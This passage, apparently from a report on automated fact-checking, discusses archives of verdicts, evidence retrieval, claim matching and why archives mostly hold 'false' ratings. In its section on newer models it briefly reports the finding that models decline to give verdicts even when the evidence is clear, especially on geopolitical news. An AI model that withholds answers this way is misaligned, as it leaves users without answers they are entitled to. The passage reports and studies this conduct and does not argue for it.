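A fairer test of judgment would give the model the fact-checker's evidence but hide the conclusion. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a language model checks each sentence of a fact-checking article and removes those that name a rating, quote the fact-checker's conclusion or strongly imply that the claim is true or false. The model under test receives only the remaining text. Running the PolitiFact experiment with and without such sentences would show how much of the gain came from the evidence. The remaining text would probably still lean toward the verdict, because a fact-checker chooses which facts to put in an article.

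*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of evidence, neither containing a rating, on four collections of claims. The first was documents that a simple search program picked because they shared words with the claim. The second was *annotated evidence*, the passages that people had already marked as settling the claim. For two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, annotated evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points over the search program's documents.

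*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) reports a similar gap. One method's accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when it had to search full document collections instead of ones that annotation had already narrowed down. So people who select the right evidence add a lot to an assistant's accuracy, even if they never tell it what to conclude.

But that comparison is with poor search. Usmanova and colleagues also tested a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and included a condition with no evidence. They used two of the collections. AVeriTeC holds political and social media claims that fact-checkers had examined, and ClimateCheck holds social media posts about the climate.

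| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| One search by shared words | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Up to two rounds of search | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Annotated evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

With annotated evidence, the model got only four more claims right on AVeriTeC than it did with no evidence, and only one more on ClimateCheck. Poor search results lowered accuracy by far more than annotated evidence raised it. On AVeriTeC, the model got 51 claims right from memory and reasoning, but only 24 after it read what the search program had found.

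The likely reason is that the documents were mostly irrelevant. On AVeriTeC, the search program recovered only about 13% of the evidence annotators had identified. Usmanova and colleagues, in the prompts they published for the Llama models, ask how the evidence bears on the claim and offer "Not Enough Information" as an answer when the evidence is insufficient. A model that followed such instructions would have to give that answer when it read irrelevant pages, even if it would have correctly judged the claim false without them.

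This suggests that archives of verdicts do so well in experiments partly because they make the search much easier, and not only because they save the assistant from having to judge. The PolitiFact database had one short summary for each claim, worded much like the query, and simple search found it almost every time. Evidence on the open web is scattered over many pages, most of which use different words.

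The 81% accuracy without evidence may also be too high, because AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks that are several years old, and Claude Opus 4.8 may have recalled some of the verdicts from its training. The samples are small, and the labels are imperfect. When two language models reviewed 40 errors from the wider study, both classed 38% of them as debatable or as mistakes in the label. Usmanova and colleagues therefore treat differences of less than about five points as noise, which would include the one-claim difference on ClimateCheck.

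SciFact, the medical collection among the four, holds about 1,400 expert-written claims about biomedical findings, along with research abstracts to check them against. Annotated evidence raised the accuracy of the Llama models there by 18 and 19 points. A doctor who asks an assistant about a treatment faces a related problem, since an answer based on the wrong study can be worse than one based on no study. But clinical guidelines, unlike research abstracts, also weigh studies against each other and recommend what to do. The SciFact result therefore supports selecting medical evidence carefully, but it doesn't show whether a tool confined to curated guidelines would beat a strong general model.

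### Judging from a live web search

If the search is good enough, an assistant may not need anyone to select the evidence. Putta, Devasier and Li (2025), in *ClaimCheck*, built a fact-checking system around Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. The system works in steps:

1. The model plans search queries for the claim.
2. The program runs them on Google and collects the resulting articles.
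3. The model summarizes what each article says about the claim and discards the unhelpful ones.
4. It combines the summaries into one analysis and asks for another search if something is missing.
5. It chooses a verdict and explains it.

Putta and colleagues tested ClaimCheck on 500 AVeriTeC claims, with four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence. They let the system read only pages older than the claim's recorded publication date. This excluded the fact-check that produced the official label, but the system could still have read an earlier fact-check of the same rumor.

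ClaimCheck chose the official verdict for 76.4% of the claims, compared with 75.2% for HerO and 72.4% for InFact. HerO and InFact used much larger models and searched a fixed store of roughly 1,000 web articles per claim, which included the evidence annotators had used. The store had no archive of ratings, so all three systems judged the claims themselves. These figures therefore compare evidence collected in advance with evidence ClaimCheck found through live search.

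The difference between 76.4% and 75.2% is only six claims out of 500, though Putta and colleagues call their result state of the art. By Usmanova and colleagues' five-point standard, the three systems performed about equally well. This is still a good result for live search, because a small model that had to find its own evidence did no worse than larger models that had access to the annotators' evidence.

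ClaimCheck also did about as well as GPT-4o with OpenAI's web search, which scored 74.6%. Putta and colleagues couldn't restrict that search by date, and GPT-4o often retrieved the fact-checks that the labels came from, while ClaimCheck worked without those fact-checks.

The gap between having evidence and having none was much larger. Without evidence, Qwen3-4B got 52.0% and GPT-4o got 53.2%. Since 61% of the 500 claims were refuted, a program that always answered "refuted" would have beaten both. Qwen3-4B's low score suggests that it hadn't memorized the verdicts, so most of ClaimCheck's success probably came from the evidence it read.

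Reasoning improved accuracy more in ClaimCheck than in the PolitiFact experiment. On a sample of 100 claims, ClaimCheck got 75% right when its model reasoned at length at every step and 54% when it didn't. DeVerna and colleagues found only small gains from reasoning, but they measured those gains in models that had no sources beyond their training. Longer reasoning can help a model compare five articles that disagree, but it is unlikely to reveal a trade figure that the model never learned.

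ClaimCheck agrees with fact-checkers on 76% of claims, so it disagrees with the official label on almost one in four. If the label is usually right, an assistant that could look up the verdict on such a claim would do better to repeat it. ClaimCheck's score is more relevant to claims that no fact-checker has examined yet, where the assistant can only make its own judgment or give no answer.

### Chatbots and new propaganda

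New claims are a good test of an assistant's own judgment, since few fact-checkers will have written about them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used fifteen false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The American broadcaster worked with NewsGuard, which supplied the stories and its own fact-checks of them. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In June 2026, for example, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. The leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

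In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. An answer counted as a debunking only if it rejected the story at the start, analyzed it accurately somewhere in the text and came to the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time, and all six corrected the premise about the monastery.

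NPR's standard was fairly strict. When asked about a false report that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that never published it. It added in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR reasonably didn't count this as a debunking, since many readers would have stopped before then.

The chatbots also left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above search results did worse than both. NPR counted an ordinary search as a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the story uncritically. A Google spokesperson objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative, and that many of the supposed failures contained useful context and links.

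The main limit of the test is that all fifteen stories were false. A chatbot that rejected every claim would have scored 100%, so the result doesn't show how well chatbots tell true stories from false ones. Wrongly dismissing real reports of an attack could do as much harm as repeating propaganda about it, but NPR's questions didn't test for that mistake.

It's also hard to say how much of this was fresh judgment. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot had found and used Turkish debunkings of conspiracy theories that hadn't been debunked in any other language. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. He and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once they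 enter the training data. So an assistant that never defers to an archive can still depend on fact-checkers for its accuracy. If they stopped publishing, its fresh judgments would probably get worse.

An earlier NewsGuard audit, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, found that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time. NewsGuard blamed web search, which made the chatbots more likely to answer but also exposed them to propaganda sites. The NPR test used different claims and scored the answers differently, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether chatbots have improved.

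### What newer models change

The models in the PolitiFact experiment are now old, and later ones are better at judging claims without evidence. Without evidence, GPT-4o got 53.2% of AVeriTeC claims right in a test by Putta and colleagues, and Claude Opus 4.8 got 81.0% right in a test by Usmanova and colleagues. The samples differ, and the newer model may remember more of the verdicts, but a 28-point gap is too large to attribute to labeling noise.

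Models are less likely to have memorized the answers when they are tested on newer claims. *LiveFact* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 1,390 fake claims in data from November 2025, and supplied evidence that explicitly contradicted each one. The model labeled 83% of them fake. According to *LiveFact*, the main weakness of such models is that they are too cautious and tend to decline to give a verdict even when the evidence is clear, especially on sensitive geopolitical news. An archive's verdict might also help by making models less likely to withhold an answer in these cases.

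*Beyond Verdicts* (2026) looked at whether models reach their conclusions for the same reasons as human fact-checkers. In a small check on ten false claims from 2025 and 2026, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B each rejected most of them. GPT-5's reasoning matched the humans' in 65% of cases, Claude's in 28% and Qwen's in 12%. A model that rejects a false claim for a different reason is scored as accurate whether it found a second flaw, which would make its agreement with the fact-checker more valuable, or relied on a bad argument.

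We can apply the earlier rule for deferring to the two AVeriTeC scores without evidence, again with *v* = 0.95 and *w* = 0.4. An assistant that is right 53% of the time on its own should defer if it is at least 24% sure that the stored verdict fits the user's claim. An assistant that is right 81% of the time should defer only if it is at least about 75% sure.

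## How does an assistant find the right verdict, and how often does it pick the wrong one?

The way an assistant searches the archive affects how sure it can be that a verdict fits. A system can match claims in up to four steps. It extracts the claim from the user's message, searches the archive for similar claims, reorders the candidates, and decides whether any of them applies. Many systems skip some of these steps.

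*SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in claim matching and gives a German social media post as an example. The post jokes that anyone who believes in elections must also believe that the regulatory office cleans the kitchen. It adds that voters accept a foreign administration under the "occupier statute" only by voting, so a turnout below 50% would make the statute invalid. Some of these words come from an image attached to the post. A fact-checker linked the post to a much shorter claim, "Germany is an occupied country."

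The Western Allies supervised West Germany under the Occupation Statute from 1949 to 1955. A fact-check that rejects the claim that Germany is still occupied therefore also answers the post, since low turnout can't invalidate a statute that lapsed decades ago. But the post assumes the occupation without stating it, so a program would struggle to find the link.

### From a message to a list of candidates

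An assistant could extract at least two claims from the German post: that low turnout would invalidate the statute, and that a foreign administration still governs Germany. Only the second resembles the stored claim. *o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) includes another post with several claims, which asserts that Pfizer knew its Covid-19 vaccine harmed fetuses, that the vaccine was not 95% effective, and that the true figure was 12%. The stored claim covers only the 12% figure, so its verdict doesn't help a user who asks about pregnancy.

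Some systems have a language model rewrite the message as a plain statement before the search. Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, tried this with GPT-4o on 721 claims unlike those in their other tests. When only the first search result counted, rewriting raised a small embedding model's score from 0.43 to 0.49, but a much larger model's only from 0.55 to 0.56. The language model may also change the claim before anyone checks it. For that reason, Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues (2026), in *CLAIMGATE*, avoided rewriting in their system for checking spoken claims against statutes and medical guidance.

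The simplest kind of search looks for shared words. BM25, a standard formula from the 1990s, scores a stored claim by the words it shares with the message. Rare words add more to the score than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and longer texts score lower for the same matches. In the original German, the post and the stored claim share only "ist" and "ein" ("is" and "a"), which add almost nothing, so BM25 would probably rank many claims about elections above the right one.

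Embedding search compares meanings instead. The program turns the post and each stored claim into embeddings, the lists of numbers that Snopes' FactBot also uses, and computes the cosine similarity of each pair:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A good embedding model may place "foreign administration" close to "occupied country" even though they share no words. In a test by Forcha and colleagues on 67 claims about traffic law, embedding search put the right section of the law among the top five results for 92.5% of claims, compared with 50.7% for BM25. In one of the tests by Magomere and colleagues, even light typos lowered BM25's score by 15 points but did not lower the score of their strongest embedding model.

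The search has to be fast because it covers hundreds of thousands of claims. A slower model can then *rerank* the best 50 or so by reading each one alongside the message. TIFIN India, a team in the SemEval contest, translated everything into English, retrieved 50 claims by embedding, and had a large language model rerank them. It then merged the model's top ten with the embedding search's top ten by *reciprocal rank fusion*, which adds up 1/(*k* + the claim's rank) from each list, where *k* is usually 60. A claim ranked first in one list and fifth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/65, or about 0.032, while a claim ranked first in one list and missing from the other scores only about 0.016.

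Reranking isn't always worthwhile. Another team, RACAI, skipped it, trained its embedding model on the contest data instead, and scored almost exactly the same as TIFIN India on posts and claims in one language. Magomere and colleagues found that reranking helped weak embedding models a lot but could worsen a strong one's results when the stored claims were short.

### What the SemEval scores measure

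The contest used MultiClaim, a dataset of 205,751 claims from 142 fact-checking organizations and 28,092 social media posts. Fact-checkers had linked the posts to claims through ClaimReview tags or the warnings that Facebook and Instagram put on posts. For the final test, the organizers collected newer posts, from as late as March 2024. One track had 4,276 posts in ten languages, each with a matching claim in the same language. The other had 4,000 posts whose matching claims could be in any of eleven languages.

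For every post, a system had to return ten claims from the archive. The organizers scored the results by *success@10*:

success@10 = (1/*N*) Σ 1(a relevant claim is in the top ten for post *i*)

Here *N* is the number of posts, and the term after the sum is 1 if at least one of the ten claims is relevant and 0 otherwise. The table shows three of the 31 teams and two of the organizers' baselines:

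| System | Same language | Across languages |
|---|---|---|
| PINGAN AI, first in both tracks | 0.960 | 0.859 |
| RACAI | 0.938 | 0.825 |
| TIFIN India | 0.938 | 0.810 |
| Multilingual E5 Large, an embedding model | 0.859 | 0.637 |
| BM25, on English translations | 0.812 | 0.603 |

BM25's score of 0.812 suggests that most posts share some distinctive words with the right claim, so the German example is harder than average. The 0.960 average weights each language equally, although the Thai posts had only 583 claims to search and the English posts had 145,287. The winner scored 0.916 on English. In the other track, 44% of the linked pairs joined a Hindi post to an English claim, so the result mostly reflects a few combinations of languages.

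The best score is also suspiciously high. In an inspected sample of MultiClaim's links, about 15% depended on an image or video, so the text alone couldn't identify the right claim. A system that reads only text should struggle to get much above 0.85. The test set may contain fewer such links, but a system with ten guesses can also include the right claim because it is on the same topic, without being able to identify it as the right one.

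An assistant that repeats only one verdict depends on choosing the right claim from the search results. In *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2025), Multilingual E5 put a relevant claim in the top ten for 82.9% of posts from part of the MultiClaim dataset, but put one first for only 38.8%. The second figure is somewhat too low, because MultiClaim lacks many valid links between posts and claims, and a correct first result counts as an error if no fact-checker linked it to the post. Even so, an assistant that always repeated the first verdict it found would often give a verdict on a different claim.

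Success@10 also applies only when the archive holds a match. Every post in the contest had one, so a system could never gain by returning nothing. Users will ask about many claims that no fact-checker has examined, and a search will still return the ten nearest fact-checks. The contest didn't measure how often a system would mistake one of them for an answer.

### Deciding whether any candidate applies

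The last step is therefore the most important for an assistant. A language model reads the message and each candidate, then accepts or rejects the candidate. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested seven models as filters. They counted a stored claim as relevant if the post implies it and it could help someone verify the post. Six people applied this definition to 16,000 pairs of posts and claims found by an embedding search, and judged only 16% relevant. Their agreement was about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some cases are unclear even to people.

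A filter can fail by keeping irrelevant claims or by throwing out relevant ones. The table shows both rates for some of the models. We can use these rates to calculate what share of the accepted pairs would be relevant, given that 16% were relevant before filtering.

| Model and instructions | Irrelevant pairs removed | Relevant pairs lost | Accepted pairs that are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, task description | 64% | 2% | 34% |
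| Mistral Large, question only | 73% | 4% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, step-by-step reasoning | 90% | 27% | 58% |
| Mistral Large, description and examples | 91% | 19% | 63% |
| Command R+, question only | 97% | 51% | 76% |

Mistral Large with examples was among the best at balancing keeping relevant claims against rejecting irrelevant ones, yet more than a third of the claims it accepted were irrelevant. Under the earlier rule for deferring, an assistant that is right 81% of the time on its own should repeat a verdict only if it is at least about 75% sure that the verdict matches the claim. Command R+ is the only filter in the table that reaches that level, and it rejects half of the usable verdicts. An assistant would normally use the best accepted candidate, not a random one, so its chance of a correct match should be somewhat higher than the table implies.

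The risk of a false match is greatest when nothing in the archive applies. Suppose a search returns ten irrelevant claims and a filter rejects each with probability 0.91. If its mistakes were independent, it would accept at least one of the ten with probability 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. The true figure is likely lower, because the mistakes are probably not independent and a bad candidate in tenth place is easier to reject than one in first. But a filter that looks accurate on single pairs can still accept a false match quite often when it has to reject all ten.

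Vykopal and colleagues read 420 wrong answers in which the models had explained their reasoning. About 65% of the errors came from treating a shared topic as a match. In one example, a post said that of 75 people vaccinated in a retirement home in Graz, only nine were still alive. The candidate claim was that 70% of people in the hospital with Covid-19 were fully vaccinated, which supposedly proved that the vaccine didn't work. Llama 3.1 70B correctly noted that the post was about deaths in a single home and the claim was about hospital patients, but it accepted the match because both questioned the vaccine.

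Better results are possible on other data. In *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs* (Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga, 2025), Mistral 7B correctly classified 96.9% of 1,000 pairs of claims, half of which matched. Most of its errors were missed matches, which are safer for an assistant than false matches. But in a real search, far fewer than half of the candidates apply. The irrelevant claims in the 16,000 pairs were also harder to reject, because every one had already come up in a search.

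These models also date from 2024. Qwen3 14B, a newer and fairly small model, scored a macro F1 of 0.85 on the same-language pairs in the study of retrieval bias, slightly above the best result of the older and much larger models. None of these studies tested a frontier model from 2026, which would probably do even better.

In *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims*, Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues (2025) ran the whole process on 1,000 posts in ten languages. Their system retrieved 50 fact-checks for each post, filtered and summarized them, and used the summaries and ratings to label the post true, false or unverifiable. As a filter, Mistral Large removed 90% of the irrelevant fact-checks but also removed 15% of the relevant ones. At that rate, about five irrelevant fact-checks per post would remain beside the right one.

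The retrieved fact-checks raised Mistral Large's macro F1 from 0.27 to 0.63, still well below the 0.9 that several models reached in DeVerna and colleagues' PolitiFact experiment. The search in that experiment used the archive's own wording and nearly always found the right article. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because only 120 of the 1,000 posts were anything other than false, and the model's results on those few posts largely determine its macro F1.

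### Biases in the search and the filter

Some stored claims come up far too often. When Vykopal and colleagues counted which entries Multilingual E5 ranked first, the most frequent was a fragment of website code included in the data by mistake, which came first for twelve posts. A link to a Google Drive file came first for five. Real claims with generic wording or popular subjects, such as Covid-19 and Ukraine, also turned up regardless of what the post was about.

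The similarity scores were little help in spotting wrong matches. The code fragment had an average similarity of 0.81, but nearly all of this model's first results scored between 0.8 and 1, so a developer who read 0.81 as an 81% chance of a match would be badly wrong. Filtering the results with Qwen3 8B raised the share of posts with a relevant top choice from 38.8% to 63.1%, while filtering with Llama 3.1 8B barely changed it.

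The filters' accuracy also depends on language. In the test of seven models, macro F1 was about 4.5 points lower on average when the post and the claim were in different languages. The later study of bias also tested translated instructions for the filter. With only a question and no task description, Qwen3 14B scored nine points lower when the question was in the post's language than when it was in English. Gemma 3 27B did slightly better with the translated question. Adding a task description or a few examples removed most of the disadvantage, so a developer can correct much of this bias without retraining the model.

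### How a false match turns a correct verdict into a wrong answer

The verdict in a false match may itself be correct. In a hypothetical example, the town of Ashbury closed three of its nine libraries in 2024, having briefly closed all nine in 2020. The neighboring town of Wexley closed all of its libraries in 2024. Ashbury's mayor never called libraries a waste of money, but her deputy did. A 2016 photo of a burning library in Wexley is going around online.

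| What differs | Claim and correct verdict in the archive | What the user asks about | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Ashbury closed all its libraries in 2024": False | "Ashbury did not close all its libraries in 2024" | True |
| Number | "Ashbury closed nine libraries in 2024": False | "Ashbury closed three libraries in 2024" | True |
| Date | "Ashbury closed all its libraries in 2024": False | "Ashbury closed all its libraries in 2020" | True |
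| Place | "Ashbury closed all its libraries in 2024": False | "Wexley closed all its libraries in 2024" | True |
| Speaker | "The mayor called libraries a waste of money": False | "The deputy mayor called libraries a waste of money" | True |
| Weaker claim | "Ashbury closed all its libraries in 2024": False | "Ashbury closed some of its libraries in 2024" | True |
| Stronger claim | "Ashbury closed some of its libraries in 2024": True | "Ashbury closed all its libraries in 2024" | False |
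| Reused image | "This photo shows a library fire in Ashbury in 2024": False | The same photo, with the caption "Wexley, 2016" | True |

In every row, an assistant that copied the rating would give the wrong answer and cite a sound fact-check in support. The two claims are also so similar that a search would probably rank the stored claim near the top.

Some researchers don't regard such pairs as errors. Magomere and colleagues treat a negated claim as a match for the original claim's fact-check, because the same article helps a reader assess both. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga likewise count two claims as a match if the same evidence can settle them. One of their pairs consists of a claim that the sitcom *Friends* would stay on Netflix throughout 2019 and a claim that it would leave after 2018. This definition makes sense for a tool that shows articles to fact-checkers, but an assistant that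 copies ratings should match two claims only if the same rating is right for both.

An assistant also can't reverse a rating just because it sees a "not". In one example, Magomere and colleagues negate "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" as "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu", which in ordinary English means that Covid-19 is less deadly than flu. Covid-19 is deadlier, so both sentences are false, and an assistant that flipped "False" to "True" would misinform the user. The two claims are *contrary*, meaning that they can't both be true but can both be false, whereas *contradictory* claims always have opposite truth values. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026), which presents a test of whether search tools detect negation, has a language model check that each claim and its negation could not both be true. The Covid-19 pair would pass that check, so an assistant would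 also need to check that the two claims could not both be false before reversing a rating.

*MedFabric* (2026) tested whether models notice when a single word in a medical statement doesn't match its source. Changes of number or direction, such as "higher" for "lower", were the easiest to detect. Swapping one plausible substance for another was harder to detect, and switching "with" and "without" was the hardest. If the search fetched the wrong passage, a model could miss all of these changes.

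A program should compare dates directly instead of using embeddings. When Vykopal and colleagues used Multilingual E5 to search for fact-checks from a given period, only 2% of the results overlapped with those of an ordinary date filter. The program can often read a claim's date from a ClaimReview field. The language model also needs instructions on what a date implies. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) includes a fact-checking model's instructions, which say that a measurement for one year does not by itself refute a claim about another. The model is also instructed to ignore passages about a different thing with the same name, as when a planet and a chemical element share one.

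A change of speaker matters only for some claims. PolitiFact's verdict on Oregon's trade would still apply if another politician had said the same sentence at the same time, but a verdict that someone never said something applies only to that person. Magomere and colleagues treat changing "According to a Harvard study" to "According to an Oxford study" as an edit that keeps the original meaning. A verdict that the study's finding is false would apply to both versions, but a verdict only that no such Harvard study existed wouldn't apply to the Oxford version.

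When one claim implies another, a "False" rating carries over from the weaker claim to the stronger one, and a "True" rating carries over the other way. If "Ashbury closed some of its libraries" is false, "Ashbury closed all its libraries" must be false too. The filters in the last step accept a stored claim if the post implies it. If that claim is false, so is the post as a whole, as with the German post and the occupied country, but if it is true, the post may still be false. The filters therefore support repeating "False" much better than repeating "True". Even when the stored claim is false, a post that makes several claims may be wrong about only one, so the assistant should tell the user which one the fact-check covers.

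Reused images are hard to match to the right verdict because fact-checkers usually rate the caption, and one picture can circulate with many captions. An assistant that matches only the picture may apply a verdict on one caption to another. An assistant that reads only text may not be able to match the post at all. The filter test included a post that said little more than "A message from a month ago", which the search had paired with a claim that a photo of Dutch protests was current. Command R+ accepted the match, though the post didn't mention a protest.

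### Making the model compare before it answers

Forcha and colleagues designed CLAIMGATE to prevent some of these errors. Its archive contains Florida and Texas traffic statutes and summaries of federal court decisions. For each spoken claim, the program finds five possible rules. The language model restates the claim as a plain rule, selects one of the five or none, quotes the deciding words, and labels the restatement and the quotation as the same, different or unrelated. Ordinary code then converts this label into "supported", "contradicted" or "not covered". The model can't cite a rule that the search didn't find, and "not covered" is always allowed.

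They tested it on 141 claims they had written themselves and kept out of development. A *serious error* meant calling a supported claim contradicted, or the reverse.

| Version | Accuracy | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, five rules | 80.1% | 5 |
| Model gives the verdict directly | 78.7% | 13 |
| Only the top rule | 74.5% | 13 |
| Ten rules | 85.1% | 10 |
| Right rule always among the five | 85.8% | 7 |
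| No rules, model answers from memory | 59.6% | 20 |

Asking the model for a comparison instead of a verdict hardly changed accuracy but led to eight fewer serious errors. When the model gave the verdict directly, it made 13 serious errors. In ten of them it called a true claim false, and most of those claims contained words such as "can't" or "only". Comparing two plain statements apparently meant the model didn't have to work through a double negative. Showing it only the top rule was worse than showing it five, mainly because the right rule was more often missing. The full system answered "not covered" for all 16 claims that no rule covered, but 16 is too few to show that it would rarely match such a claim to a rule by mistake.

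The same design also worked in medicine. The program checked 148 claims about allergies against American public health guidance and drug labels. It got 87.8% right and made five serious errors. Without the guidance, the model made 20 serious errors. In many of these, it rejected true but recent advice, such as a 2023 change in the guidance on flu shots for people with egg allergies.

The remaining errors resemble those in the Ashbury table. The system accepted a claim that the speed limit in a Texas alley is 30 miles per hour while quoting a rule that set it at 15. A few lines of code comparing the two numbers would have caught this. In a live session, it gave inconsistent answers about whether "70 kilometers per hour" matched a limit of 70 miles per hour. It also supported the claim that police can't arrest someone over a seatbelt ticket by citing *Atwater*, a Supreme Court decision that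 holds the opposite.

The model in CLAIMGATE is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, and a stronger one might avoid these mistakes, but size alone didn't help. A version with twice as many parameters corrected all five serious errors but made 13 new ones, mostly by comparing too strictly. For example, it rejected a correct statement of Florida's drunk-driving limit because the statute called 0.08 an "unlawful blood-alcohol level". Better search wouldn't solve this problem either, since the original model still made seven serious errors when it was always given the right rule.

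## Which claims does an archive cover, and which does it miss?

Fact-checkers examine only a small part of what people say and post, and they don't pick it at random. Even perfect claim matching can't find a verdict on a claim they haven't checked. Their choices therefore affect how often an assistant will find an applicable verdict, and what it can conclude when it finds none.

### How fact-checkers choose claims

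PolitiFact says it can't check every claim, so it selects the most newsworthy and significant ones. Its staff ask whether a statement rests on a verifiable fact, whether it may leave a misleading impression, whether it matters, whether others are likely to repeat it, and whether a typical person would wonder if it is true. They leave out opinions and obvious slips of the tongue.

Cazzamatta (2025), in *The truth game*, drew on 40 interviews with fact-checkers and 3,154 of their articles from eight countries. Fact-checkers first look for the kind of claim that evidence can settle, with enough data available to check it. The claim must also have spread widely already, because checking an obscure rumor could publicize it. They then consider how topical the claim is and how prominent the people involved are. Independent organizations also pay particular attention to requests from readers.

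In *Fact-Checkers as New Journalistic Mediators*, Cazzamatta (2025) studied four news agencies (Reuters, AFP, Germany's dpa and Spain's EFE) using 860 fact-checks from 2022. The agencies' fact-checkers prioritized claims that could endanger the public, such as harmful health advice. AFP's Brazilian team mentioned a reader's tip in 15.8% of its articles, and EFE in 9.3%. Reuters and dpa never mentioned one, though they may use tips without saying so.

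At least 88% of each agency's articles dealt with online rumors rather than statements by public figures. Only 1.3% of Reuters' fact-checks covered domestic politics, even though Britain had three prime ministers that year. This is partly because Meta, which owns Facebook, was paying all four agencies to check posts on its platforms and didn't let them label posts by politicians.

This way of choosing claims misses many local ones. Ryan wrote some years ago about American "fact deserts", 29 states where politicians' statements got little scrutiny. The method also misses claims shared in private. None of the four agencies monitored WhatsApp, where false claims often spread in Latin America, so they probably learned of such a claim only if a reader forwarded it.

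Claims that depend on one person's word are hard to check. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, studied 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumors about the 2022 American midterm elections. Fact-checkers examined all nine rumors about supposedly impossible vote counts, but only six of the 32 about obstacles to voting. Published totals can refute a rumor about vote counts, but there may be no record of what happened to one voter at one polling place. How far a rumor had spread mattered less than one would expect, as fact-checkers covered 54% of the most viral rumors and 47% overall.

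Technical claims rarely spread widely enough to be fact-checked. Few people will share a post about the correct dose of a rarely used drug, so a user who asks about that dose is unlikely to find a fact-check. Archives that aim to cover a whole field, such as a code of statutes or a set of drug labels, don't have this problem because their editors don't wait for a question to become popular.

### What a large archive contains

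MultiClaim, the dataset behind the SemEval contest, contains 205,751 claims from 142 organizations, spread very unevenly across languages. Peng and colleagues used the same method to build a ten-language pool for the contest's test, and more than half of its claims (145,287) were in English. Portuguese came second with 32,598, while German had 7,485 and Thai had only 583. A Thai speaker's assistant would therefore depend heavily on matching claims across languages.

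Duplicates make an archive look slightly larger than it is. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) contains 118,112 claims that 39 organizations checked in English between 1995 and 2025. Of these, 7,327 covered only 2,977 different claims, so merging the repeats would shrink the collection by about 4%. Duplication can be much heavier during a big event. In the 2022 election study, Wack and colleagues found 164 fact-checks, enough for all 135 rumors, but these covered only 63 of them. The researchers attribute the duplication partly to competition for readers.

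Nearly all archived verdicts are negative. Vykopal and colleagues sampled 1,000 MultiClaim posts, of which 880 were false, 65 unverifiable and 55 true. They had selected posts by rating and still couldn't get an even balance, so true posts may be even rarer in the full dataset. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) calculated that 8% of the verdicts in the FACTors collection were "true". Among the 26 organizations with at least 500 fact-checks, the median was 1.1%. True verdicts fell from 13% of the total in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024.

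This skew results from how fact-checkers choose claims, and they could choose differently. Wisconsin Watch, a local news organization, answers readers' questions with a yes or no, and 73.7% of its checks in FACTors rated the claim true. Newsrooms in Connecticut, North Dakota and San José have recently signed up to publish similar yes-or-no briefs, according to Ryan.

Users' questions resemble Wisconsin Watch's much more than MultiClaim's. On X, people can reply to a post and ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether the post is true. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Of the posts Grok called true or false, it called 51.4% true.

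That figure depends on Grok being right, so the researchers had a second AI system, Perplexity, judge 600 cases. When Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. The errors in the two directions roughly cancel, and correcting for them puts the share of true posts at 50.2%. Both systems might share a bias, but it would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap between that share and the archives' 8%.

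### Why a missing verdict proves little

Fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, so the lack of a verdict is evidence that a claim is true, but very weak evidence. Suppose that half of the claims users ask about are true, and that fact-checkers cover 47% of the false ones, as in the election study, and none of the true ones. Out of 200 claims, 100 true and 53 false ones would have no verdict, so a claim without a verdict would have a 65% chance (100/153) of being true. An assistant that treated every unchecked claim as true would be wrong about one time in three, even under these generous assumptions.

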